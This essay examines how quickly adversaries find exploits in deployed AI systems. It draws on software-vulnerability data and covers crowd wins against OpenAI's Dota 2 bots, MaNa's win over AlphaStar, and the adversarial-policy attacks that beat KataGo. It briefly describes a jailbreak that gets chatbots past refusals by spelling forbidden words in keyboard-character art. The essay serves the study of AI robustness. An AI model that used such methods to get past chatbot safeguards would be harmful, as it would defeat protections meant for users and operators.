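# How quickly adversaries learn to exploit a deployed AI system

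## What counts as an exploit, and which times to measure

An *adversary* is any person, group or program that gains when an AI system fails and that adapts to how the system behaves. Examples include a spammer trying to get junk mail past a filter and a player trying to beat a program in an online game. Adversaries look for *exploits*, which are repeatable ways of making the system fail that depend on a specific weakness in it rather than on being better at the task overall. Operators need to know how long this takes, because they can leave a system alone between major versions if finding an exploit takes years, but should assume that somebody already has one if it takes an afternoon.

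For decades, computer security specialists have asked how quickly adversaries learn to exploit ordinary software. Their figures help define the terms and show why the question has no answer until someone specifies a start and a finish.

### From deployment to renewed attack

The *time to first exploit* runs from a system's deployment to the first success that uses a specific weakness. Suppose a company puts a game-playing program online for anyone to challenge. Players start with little idea of where it is weak, and most of them lose. The period ends when one of them first wins by a trick.

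For software, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured something close to this in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*. They counted the days until the first exploitable flaw became public in 700 releases of 38 popular packages, including operating systems and browsers. The median was 110 days, with a range from one day to over three years. In 431 of the 700 releases (62%), the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, even though software has the most unrepaired bugs on the day of release and the first flaw should therefore be the quickest to find. The first flaws were not easy to find either, since 77% of them also affected earlier versions, where nobody had found them. Clark and colleagues concluded that the early pace of discovery depends more on attackers' familiarity with a product than on the product's quality.

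Their dates mark public disclosure, so the data omit flaws that attackers found and kept quiet about, and the true waits may be shorter. The medians are also hard to reconcile. The ratio of first wait to second is 1.54 overall, but 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source ones, when the overall figure ought to fall between the two. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. If the direction is right, a quiet first few months is weak evidence that a system is secure, because adversaries may still be learning how it works.

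A single success can be luck, or a trick that works one time in twenty. The *time to reliable exploit* runs until an adversary can make the system fail most of the time. A rough counterpart in software is the time from knowing about a flaw to having a tool that uses it. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) describes a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 flaws that their finders had not disclosed. The median time from finding a flaw to a fully working exploit was 22 days, and the average life of an undetected flaw was 6.9 years.

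The method then spreads when the finder posts a video or sells the trick, or when opponents see it used and copy it. This step lasts from the finder's success to the first success by someone who learned the method second-hand, and it can now be very short. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents could find a flaw before its public patch was out, given only a rough idea of what it concerned. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that keeping the details secret delays attackers less than it used to.

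The *fix delay* runs from the first use of an exploit to a working repair, including the time before the operator notices that something is wrong. According to SecurityWeek, the median intruder in break-ins investigated by the security firm Mandiant went unnoticed for 146 days in 2015 and for 14 days in 2025. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, gives a median of 87 days for patching flaws that attackers are known to use. The 14 and 87 days can't be added together, because one figure counts intruders and the other counts flaws, but detection no longer appears to be the slower step.

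The *time to re-exploit* runs from the repair to the next working exploit. Adversaries start this second search with what they learned from the first. In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith counted published attacks on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a procedure for exchanging cryptographic keys, and on its patched successors. After a long quiet period, one attack appeared in 1995, four more in 1996 and another four in 1997. The example is hand-picked and comes from a short position paper, but it fits the pattern in the larger software data.

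These times are easy to mix up, as one widely quoted figure shows. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit a software flaw at an estimated minus seven days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier values of 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. The time can be negative because the count starts when the vendor releases a patch. The figure therefore means that attackers now tend to exploit a flaw before the patch is released. It doesn't measure how long they needed after deployment, since the flaw may have been in the product for a week or for ten years.

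### Exploit or ordinary defeat

A system can lose because its opponent has found a weakness or because its opponent is simply better. Only the first is an exploit, and the usual way to tell them apart is to look for *non-transitivity*. Strength is normally at least roughly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a non-transitive case, A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors.

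Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, apply this test to their own attack program, which beats a superhuman Go program but loses to human amateurs. A generally stronger player would have beaten the amateurs too. The researchers also track how much computing the attacker uses, because a copy of the Go program trained for longer can beat the original, and that would not count as an exploit.

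The test should be whether the method itself would work on an ordinary opponent, not whether the person using it could beat that opponent. A Go professional who learns the trick can beat the program with it and still beat amateurs by playing normally, so comparing players would show no cycle.

Stated this way, the test also applies to systems that don't play games. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an attack on chatbots that replaces a forbidden word with a picture of it made from keyboard characters. The chatbot refuses a request containing the plain word but answers the one containing the picture, although the two requests mean the same thing. A human clerk with the same instructions would presumably refuse both. The attacker has found a gap in the chatbot's safeguards without being any better at persuasion than other people.

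Game theory supplies a measure of how large such gaps are. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the *value of the game* is what a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. The *exploitability* of a strategy is what a best-responding opponent gains above that value, a definition that *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) states formally. In slightly simplified notation:

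$$E(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

Here σ is the system's strategy, τ is any reply to it, *u* is the opponent's expected payoff, and *v* is what the opponent would get if both played perfectly. For example, suppose a program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. If a win scores one point and a loss minus one, this reply earns 0.25 points a round on average. Since *v* is zero in this game, the program's exploitability is 0.25. A program that chose all three equally often would have an exploitability of zero.

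A bot can play well against other bots and still be highly exploitable. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested four bots from an annual poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. In every match between that year's top three, the margin was below 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced opening bet). Lisý and Bowling then gave a simple program access to the bots' strategies and had it play against them. After each action by a bot, the program updated the probability of every two-card hand the bot might hold. It then chose the bet that would earn the most if both sides only checked or called from then on. Each bot lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 for a player who folds every hand.

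The least exploitable of the four had lost to another of them in the competition, so ranking them by competition results would have put those two in the wrong order for exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem that scoring against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that rely on those opponents' quirks and are themselves open to exploitation.

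Lisý and Bowling's figures are lower bounds, since a perfect opponent would win at least as much as their simple program. A search can also miss an exploit that exists. Against a bot of a different design, with only a few bet sizes allowed, the simple program lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a full best response would have won 90.

Exploitability, though, measures how much can be lost, not how long an adversary takes to find the weakness. Two locks may guard the same sum of money, one with a three-digit code and the other with a ten-digit code. The possible loss is the same, but the ten-digit code takes far longer to find. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) makes this point about game-playing agents: two of them can have the same exploitability but differ in how much training an opponent needs to learn to beat them. The difficulty of finding the weakness is what bears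 on how fast adversaries learn.

### What sets the pace

The first distinction among adversaries is how much access they have to the system. Those with *black-box* access can only play against it or send it queries. In one form of *gray-box* access, they can run a private copy and try any input, but can't see its inner workings. Those with *white-box* access can read everything, including the model's design and training data.

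The evidence that better access speeds discovery is mixed. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) note in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that attacks which see only a model's final decisions can match white-box techniques, given enough queries. Limited access therefore makes an exploit take more work but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In the software data of Clark and colleagues, open-source releases, whose code anyone can read, lasted a median of 115 days before the first public flaw, against 98 for closed-source ones. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that openness is harmless, but being able to read the code apparently didn't speed discovery much. An adversary with a private copy of the system can also practice attacks where the operator can't observe them.

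How quickly attackers learn also depends on the feedback they get. An attacker who sees a filter's confidence drop from 98% to 91% knows that the last change helped, and so learns much more than one who sees only "blocked" again. Delayed feedback slows learning. A game ends in minutes with the result on the screen, while someone testing a fraud filter may wait days to learn whether a payment went through. The consequences of a failed attempt matter too. A player loses a few minutes, a fraudster may lose the account, and a military force can lose the crew that tried the tactic.

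More adversaries make more attempts, and when they share what they learn, fewer of those attempts repeat old mistakes. Clark and colleagues conjecture that tools built to find one flaw make the next one easier to find, and that news of a first success draws in other attackers. Some adversaries are now programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws.

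A *frozen system* stays the same while adversaries study it, so everything they learn about it stays true. Wang and colleagues assume a frozen opponent and call this the common case for trained models. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that a deployed model cannot redraw its decision boundary in response to an attack in progress, and they argue for added defences that reject or mislead suspicious queries. Li (2026) goes further in *Metis AI*, arguing that every fixed defence makes itself obsolete because adversaries move to whatever point it leaves weakest. That seems right as a tendency, but Li argues from earlier theory and gives no measured rate. The remark that spammers on a hobby forum would get round any detection method "within weeks" is an illustration, so whether it takes weeks or years still has to be measured.

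### Calendar time and effort

Suppose a weakness takes 1,000 hours of searching to find. One person working round the clock would find it in almost 42 days, while a thousand people working in parallel would find the same weakness in the same system in an hour.

Any statement about speed needs two numbers: the days that passed and the *exposure*, meaning the total opportunity adversaries had, measured in games, hours, queries or days of use. Exposure describes the system better, but operators have to plan around calendar time. Converting between them requires an estimate of how much effort adversaries put in per day. The 110-day median for software is calendar time only. Nobody knows how many hours attackers spent during that time, and for an obscure product the number may be close to zero.

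Dividing by a thousand also overstates how much the crowd speeds up the search. It works only if attempts are independent random draws, so it fails when each discovery depends on the one before or when all thousand people begin with the same obvious ideas. Real cases probably fall somewhere in between, which is one reason to prefer records that count attempts. These counts also let researchers estimate a *hazard rate*, the chance of a first exploit per unit of exposure, and make some use of *censored cases*, systems that nobody had yet beaten when observation ended.

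Games provide those counts. A server can log every attempt, the rules determine who won, and researchers can replay the contest as often as they like (Lisý and Bowling averaged each result over 100,000 hands). But little is at stake in games, which makes them weaker evidence. A hobbyist may lose interest after an evening, and a researcher who finds a trick usually publishes it, whereas a criminal or an army would keep it secret.

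Wars are a better guide to what determined adversaries can do, because both sides have strong reasons to find the other's weaknesses quickly and can put thousands of people on the problem. But the participants hide what they know, and archives usually record when a countermeasure was first used in the field, well after someone first thought of it. Hardly anyone counted the failed attempts. Military records can therefore provide calendar times, often rough ones, but seldom the amount of effort involved.

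## How crowds of players beat the Dota 2 bots

Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and spends gold on items that make the hero stronger. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base towards the other, past towers that guard the route. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. An even game lasts about 45 minutes.

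OpenAI twice let the public try to beat a program that played Dota 2. Both programs learned by *self-play*, which means they repeatedly played copies of themselves and adjusted towards whatever won. This gives a program far more practice than any human could get, but only in situations that the copies bring about, so it never practises against a tactic that no copy tries.

### The one-against-one bot of 2017

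OpenAI's first bot played a shorter, one-on-one version of the game, which a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. In August 2017 OpenAI took it to The International, the game's biggest tournament. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), on 7 August the bot won all six games against two strong players, Blitz and CC&C, but lost one of three games to the professional Pajkatt.

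Pajkatt had bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand collects charges when enemies cast spells nearby, and its owner can use them to heal. The bot was very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never encountered an early wand in training, so it didn't allow for the extra health. Pajkatt drew it into a fight, healed himself and won. He took three games to beat the bot, and he seems to have been probing it on purpose. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast interview, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that Pajkatt noticed the gap and wondered what would happen if he pushed on it.

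OpenAI repaired the bot by adding the early wand to the fixed list from which it chose the bot's items in training. The team worked through the night and had training running again by 11 on Tuesday morning. On Wednesday afternoon the bot played Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, and won all ten games. The fix delay was therefore about two days. OpenAI doesn't report whether Arteezy tried the wand, so the evidence that the repair worked is indirect.

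Meanwhile, the extra training had produced a new weakness. Three hours before Arteezy arrived, OpenAI's semi-professional tester noticed that the bot was taking needless damage at the start of each game. He tried to exploit this and lost five times before he succeeded. The bot had learned to look weak and then turn on anyone who attacked, which evidently worked against copies of itself. The team used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and a few more hours of self-play removed the habit.

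On Thursday the bot played Sumail, a leading one-against-one player whom several of the others had expected to work out how to beat it. He lost 0–6 to that day's version and called it unbeatable, then played Wednesday's version and won 2–1. OpenAI's first announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), called the bot undefeated against him, which is true only of Thursday's version. That version had an extra day of training, but this seems too little to explain the whole difference if the gain was similar to the next day's, when Friday's bot beat Thursday's only 60% of the time. Sumail probably also learned something from his six defeats, although three games are limited evidence.

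The public had many more attempts than the professionals, who each played only a few games against a bot that changed from day to day. OpenAI set up about 50 computers at the tournament, and visitors played over 1,000 games, trying to win "by any means possible". The game's publisher, Valve, offered 50 cosmetic items as prizes for beating the bot, and Hypertext (2017) reported that all of them were gone by the end of the night. Dot Esports reported that the winners were not professionals. OpenAI didn't publish the number of human wins, but the prizes suggest at least 50.

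It sorted the successful exploits into three kinds. In *creep pulling*, the player kept luring the bot's creeps into chasing him just as they appeared. He ran around the map with dozens of them behind him, and the bot's tower eventually fell to attrition. The tactic looks absurd, which is presumably why no copy of the bot had tried it often enough for the others to learn to counter it.

Other visitors bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made them much faster than the bot from the start. They used the speed to get a quick first kill and then had to turn that lead into a second kill. As with the wand, the bot's weakness involved the choice of items. It could have learned to deal with a faster opponent, but it hadn't faced one of this kind in training.

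The last method was to kill the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five *razes*, a damaging spell, in a short time. OpenAI counted this as an exploit, but it took a lot of skill. The players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, when 58% of all players were below 3,000. A human hit by that many razes would presumably die too. The bot may have been bad at avoiding an early burst of damage, but this method is closer to ordinary good play than the other two.

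OpenAI wrote that it could fix all of these the same way it fixed the wand. That is plausible, but it means adding each situation to training after somebody has found it.

One professional played hundreds of games against the bot after the tournament and raised his win rate to 20 or 30%. OpenAI's Szymon Sidor said in the Y Combinator interview that the player used no special trick and had become about as good as the bot at what it did. By contrast, a crowd of amateurs found repeatable ways to win within a day.

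### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played the full five-against-five game. It lost to two professional teams in August 2018, but after eight more months of development it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Five days later the company opened it to the public as OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known the earlier bot was exploitable and wanted to find out how exploitable this one was.

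Arena was due to run for 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April until 11:59 p.m. on Sunday. Anyone with an account on Steam, Valve's game platform, could enter. The bots were frozen copies that OpenAI had exported from training a few days earlier. Teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and could not use a few items that let one player control several units.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the final count, the bots won 99.4% of their 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. They lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

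Not all press reports from the time match the paper's totals. The totals that OpenAI posted on Twitter, which appear in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), do match. But GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins instead of 7,215, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports 42 winning teams, where the paper reports 42 games lost by the bots. The paper is the better source, partly because it explains the largest discrepancy. Human teams abandoned 3,140 games, some before play began, and OpenAI counted these as wins for the bots. Subtracting them from 7,215 leaves 4,075.

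Counting abandoned games as wins for the bots is reasonable for measuring the bots' strength, since most of the teams that quit were probably losing. It is less reasonable for measuring how much chance players had to learn the bots' weaknesses, because a team that quits after choosing heroes has learned almost nothing. People won 42 of the 4,117 games they played to the end, or 1.0%, compared with 0.6% when abandoned games are included.

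GamesBeat reported that the first human win came in game 459, 6 hours and 9 minutes after the start. A test that stopped after 400 games would have recorded no losses for the bots. Only three teams won in the first 1,000 games.

Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat the bots, winning in about 45 minutes with a 34–24 lead in kills. The team may have won through ordinary skill, without exploiting a weakness in the bots. If so, the first exploit came later, so 459 games is a lower bound on the time to first exploit in Arena.

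### How the winning teams did it

One team won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports, it attacked the bots' buildings and avoided their heroes. The players used *split-pushing*, which meant advancing along one of the map's three routes and staying away from large fights. They also killed the bots' creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them.

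The team also used invisibility heavily, which the bots handled badly. Players could escape an ambush, or appear beside a building, damage it and vanish. The bots were slow to defend their Ancient, too. The team bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed.

Split-pushing is a normal tactic that sometimes beats human teams too, but good human opponents would look for invisible attackers and rush home to save the building that decides the game. The method depended on the bots doing neither, so it meets the definition of an exploit. It was reliable for the team that used it, which won ten games in a row.

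Self-play is a likely explanation. Berner and colleagues write that the bots relied heavily on large group battles and were extremely good at them. A copy that avoided these battles would have had to win some other way, and few copies seem to have found one. Earlier in training, the bots fell far behind whenever the enemy refused to fight at the start. The final version handled this better, but in 45,000 years' worth of games against itself, it may seldom have met five opponents who wouldn't fight.

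Some of these weaknesses were old. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reported that in an exhibition match in August 2018, the strong human players facing the bots escaped several times by turning invisible, and that OpenAI knew about the problem. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018 Results* that it needed to remove the last hand-written rules from the program, but such rules still chose the bots' items in Arena. The early wand took two days to fix because it only required adding an item to a list. The invisibility problem remained after eight months because nobody could write a one-line rule for playing against an unseen enemy.

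Players pooled what they found while Arena was still running. They compared notes on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service, and hundreds of thousands of people watched games on live streams. Vice's *We Will Win* reports that after a game played by Niklas "Wagamama" Högström, a Swedish player, others concluded that the bots defended poorly against split-pushing and never destroyed their own damaged towers, which players do to deny the enemy the reward. Wagamama said he expected the humans to prevail because they were learning and the bots were not.

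The players had only black-box access to the bots, but they could also question the OpenAI team that had built them. During the event, a team member, nadipity, hosted a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Staff confirmed there that fixed rules decided when the bots bought healing items and *wards*, which reveal parts of the map. They said the bots were surprisingly bad at placing wards, and agreed with a participant who pointed out that the bots didn't receive all the information a human player sees.

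When Vice published its article, nine teams had won, and Brockman said that nobody had beaten the bots twice in a row. By Sunday night, one team had beaten them ten times in a row. ONE Esports doesn't report how much of its method this team learned from others, so it is harder to trace how the exploit spread than to show that it worked. A statistical test would be needed to tell whether players as a whole improved over the weekend.

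### Two readings of the same weekend

Brockman told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written game bots. He took this as a reason to be confident that later AI systems could be made hard to subvert.

In 2017 at least 50 visitors who weren't professionals had beaten the earlier bot in more than 1,000 games. In Arena, the players who won had an average rating of 6,500, far above the ordinary player's. One likely reason is that OpenAI had by then randomised items and other conditions in training, so an unusual purchase was no longer enough to confuse the bots. Whatever the ten-win team had discovered, carrying it out still took an organised and skilful team.

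The argument on the players' side is that they didn't face the bots for long enough. Wagamama was predicting what would happen over time, and 78 hours is not long. The average team played 2.3 games. GamesBeat gives a win rate of 24% for the teams that won at least once, which implies that they played about 175 games in total, or six each. Persistence may have helped them win, although winning also gives teams more reason to keep playing.

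Players also objected to the short list of heroes. One participant in the Reddit session calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 line-ups of five, while the full 117 allow about 168 million. Another argued that the missing heroes would have given people many more ways to attack the bots' weak points. OpenAI's staff replied that the program had quickly learned most of the heroes in trials with up to 80, but said they hadn't fully checked this.

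The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are talking about different times. Brockman had asked in Vice whether top teams could learn to beat the bots consistently, and whether anyone would find a trick that let low-ranked teams win. One top team did learn to win consistently within the 78 hours that Arena was open. Nobody had found a trick for low-ranked teams when OpenAI closed Arena, which it did because every update to the game would have left the bots further behind. The record therefore ends after 7,257 games without an exploit that anybody could use, and it is unknown whether more games would have produced one.

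### MaNa against AlphaStar

People sometimes tell the same story about a single expert's win over another program, AlphaStar. The AI company DeepMind built it to play StarCraft II, a game in which each player builds an economy and an army. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, shortly after beating his team-mate Dario "TLO" Wünsch by the same score. MaNa won a single live-streamed rematch in January 2019.

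MaNa never played the same opponent twice, so his win in the sixth game doesn't show that he needed the first five to find a weakness. AlphaStar was a collection of separately trained programs, and *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, explains that the two professionals lost ten games to ten different programs. MaNa then beat an eleventh, which had trained for only seven days. It had to move its view around the map as a human does, while the earlier programs could see everything within range of their units at once.

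MaNa seems to have found the weakness during the game. He scouted carefully, saw that the program was building large numbers of Stalkers, and answered with Immortals, a heavier unit that beats them. He also kept threatening its base with a flying transport that carried two Immortals. Several viewers commenting under the report thought this was the turning point. They thought the program had been ahead, but it got stuck responding to the transport and then hesitated when MaNa's main army attacked. One of them suggested that he had also learned from his defeats what such programs tend to do.

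This is forum users' opinion about one game, and a prototype with a week's training may simply have been weaker. DeepMind rated its camera-using version almost as highly as the original, but based that rating on games between its own programs, which wouldn't reveal a blind spot they shared. A professional would normally send a few units to deal with a transport and carry on, so MaNa probably did win with an exploit. He had no chance to try it again on the same program, so its reliability is unknown.

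## How automated search found a weakness in Go programs

People had 78 hours to study the bots in Arena, but they have had since 2019 to study KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Enthusiasts and professionals play against it and use it to check their own games. In late 2022 Wang and colleagues published two ways of beating it that, as far as they knew, nobody had used before.

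Players had found other faults in Go programs by then. Early programs of this type misread *ladders*, long zigzag chases across the board, and made mistakes in a complicated corner opening called Mi Yuting's flying dagger. Developers produced countermeasures for both. In an online discussion with KataGo's creator, David Wu, one of the attackers said theirs was the first method they knew of that consistently beat top programs without replaying a fixed sequence of moves, even when those programs used substantial search.

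In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search then plays out promising moves and likely replies, adding one position at each step, which the network also evaluates. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the strongest well-tested version of 2022 played like a weak professional, and that it overtook the best humans at around 128 search steps per move. At 512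 steps it was over 600 rating points above the world's top player, so it should win about 97 of 100 games between them.

### Training an adversary against one opponent

KataGo learned by self-play, as the Dota 2 bots did. Wang and colleagues kept most of its training method but changed the opponent. They trained a new, much smaller network by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. They call this method *victim-play*. They needed only gray-box access, which is available to anyone who can run a copy of a Go program.

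The adversary also needed a different kind of search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own network, since the opponent is a copy. That doesn't work against a different program. So whenever the adversary's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it drew the reply from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave. On its own turns, it followed the move with the highest score under the usual formula for this kind of search, slightly simplified here:

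$$\text{score}(c) = \bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, \pi(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

Here *x* is the current position and *c* is the position after a candidate move. *V̄(c)* is the average estimated value of the positions examined beyond *c*, π*(c)* is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move, and *S* is the number of positions examined from a given position. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours less-explored moves. Each time the search follows a move, *S(c)* grows and the second term shrinks, so the search gradually concentrates on the moves with the best results. Because the search includes KataGo's replies, a reckless move scores well if KataGo is likely to answer it badly, even if any other opponent would exploit it.

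These predictions were exact only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating KataGo's full search within the adversary's own search, which was more accurate but multiplied the computation required by the number of steps in KataGo's search. They used the less accurate predictions for most of the work.

The adversary's network started with random values, so at first it lost almost every game. A program normally learns very little from losing every game, but networks of KataGo's design also predict details such as which side will own each point, and the adversary could learn those from a lost game. The attackers also used a *curriculum*, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish old versions from throughout its training, so the adversary could begin against a weak one and move to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games.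 In the later of the two attacks, once the adversary could beat the strongest version playing without search, the attackers raised KataGo's search in stages from 2 steps per move to 131,072.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, a data-centre graphics chip. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary's training used at most about 0.13% as much computing.

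The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner, scattered a few stones in the large area that KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo passed in reply, which ended the game. The automatic scoring rules give a player an empty area only if it touches no enemy stones, so the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, even though it was one move from losing by 86.

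Some Go players objected that this wasn't a real exploit. Two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were as good as captured and given KataGo the win. But KataGo had trained under these computer rules, among others, and the attackers had set it to play by them, so this was a repeatable failure at its assigned task. The failure was narrow, though, since the trick stopped working once KataGo searched 32 steps per move. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, suggest that the flaw may have lasted for years because it didn't affect games against people, so they had no reason to look for it.

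The weakness wasn't well hidden. Wang and colleagues also tested some crude hand-written attacks, and one that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. Anyone who had tried this might have noticed a problem within an afternoon. KataGo went years without a known exploit partly because few people were trying to make it fail. Most users wanted it to teach them Go, whereas the visitors who beat OpenAI's first Dota bot had prizes to play for.

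### Rings of stones

The attackers then patched KataGo themselves, forbidding it to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The pass attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The attackers then trained a new adversary against this version, and it found a much more serious weakness.

A *cyclic group* is a group of stones that closes into a ring. The adversary first places some stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones form the ring. It then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the empty points next to the ring one by one until it can capture the whole group, which is usually large enough to decide the game. A competent human would see the danger and either break out or capture some of the surrounding stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

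This attack took far more computing, at 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the amount that had gone into KataGo. It used about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's own total, but the later games required a lot of computing because KataGo was searching so deeply in them.

| Attack | GPU-days of training | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | None | 99.9% |
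| Cyclic, early version | 750 | 4,096 (patched) | 64.6% |
| Cyclic, later version | 1,206 | 4,096 (patched) | 94% |
| Cyclic, final version | 2,223 | 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% |
| Cyclic, final version | 2,223 | 4,096 (unpatched) | 97.3% |
| Cyclic, final version | 2,223 | 1 million (unpatched) | 82% |
| Cyclic, final version | 2,223 | 10 million (unpatched) | 72% |

The last two win rates come from only 50 games each. The adversary used 600 search steps per move throughout.

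After 1,206 GPU-days of training, the exploit already worked reliably against a superhuman opponent, and much of the remaining training was against versions that searched more deeply. GPU-days measure computing effort, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many calendar days the work took. A hundred GPUs running in parallel could in principle have done all the training in a little over three weeks.

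Wu's theory is that KataGo misjudges rings because of how its network counts liberties. The network is mainly *convolutional*, which means that at each layer, information travels only between neighbouring points on the board. An easy way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a line of stones or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and start again, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A ring with six liberties might look as if it had twelve or eighteen, and so seem safe.

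Wu was over 70% confident in the broad outline of this account. The best evidence is that KataGo judges these positions correctly when someone edits them to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain just as trapped. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was similar through layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few places at layer 26. This is consistent with a fault specific to rings, but it doesn't show that the fault is double counting.

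Small rings cause no trouble because they occur in nearly every game, so the network has had plenty of practice with them. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. KataGo therefore had few chances to learn the correct rule in self-play, and a human opponent who wasn't looking for the fault would seldom have encountered it.

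More search helps KataGo avoid some of these losses, but not all of them. The team's Go expert took ten games KataGo had lost and found the last move in each at which it could still have won. KataGo had chosen wrongly every time with 1,600 steps of search, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of the ten. The adversary also improved when it trained against deeper search. It learned to set traps that took longer to close, and the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, up from 6.4. In five positions from games where KataGo had used a million steps, it still chose the losing move when given a billion.

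### From the program to people

The attackers let the public play against the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17-kyu, a novice level, so its method of attack was the only part of its play worth copying.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, learned that method by studying records of the adversary's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. Without computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo built by someone else and then the strongest bot available on KGS. *Human games*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the work, notes that he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

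He then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone head start would normally beat any opponent, human or machine. By comparison, Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, won two games out of three against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone head start.

Nobody seems to have recorded how long Pelrine studied. He told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. His results were in the news by mid-February 2023, but we can't usefully estimate his learning time from that date because he belonged to the team and could have seen the games before anyone else.

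How outsiders learned the attack is better documented. FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* dates the disclosure of the cyclic attack to December 2022. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on a Go server's forum, players studied the published games and reduced the method to a few diagrams. One player captured a large group from a KataGo bot but still lost because they had neglected the rest of the board. Another then beat a bot that searched 50 steps per move. A post of 18 February in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) links to what appears to be this win, dates it to two months earlier and gives the player's rank as 5-kyu, an intermediate amateur rank.

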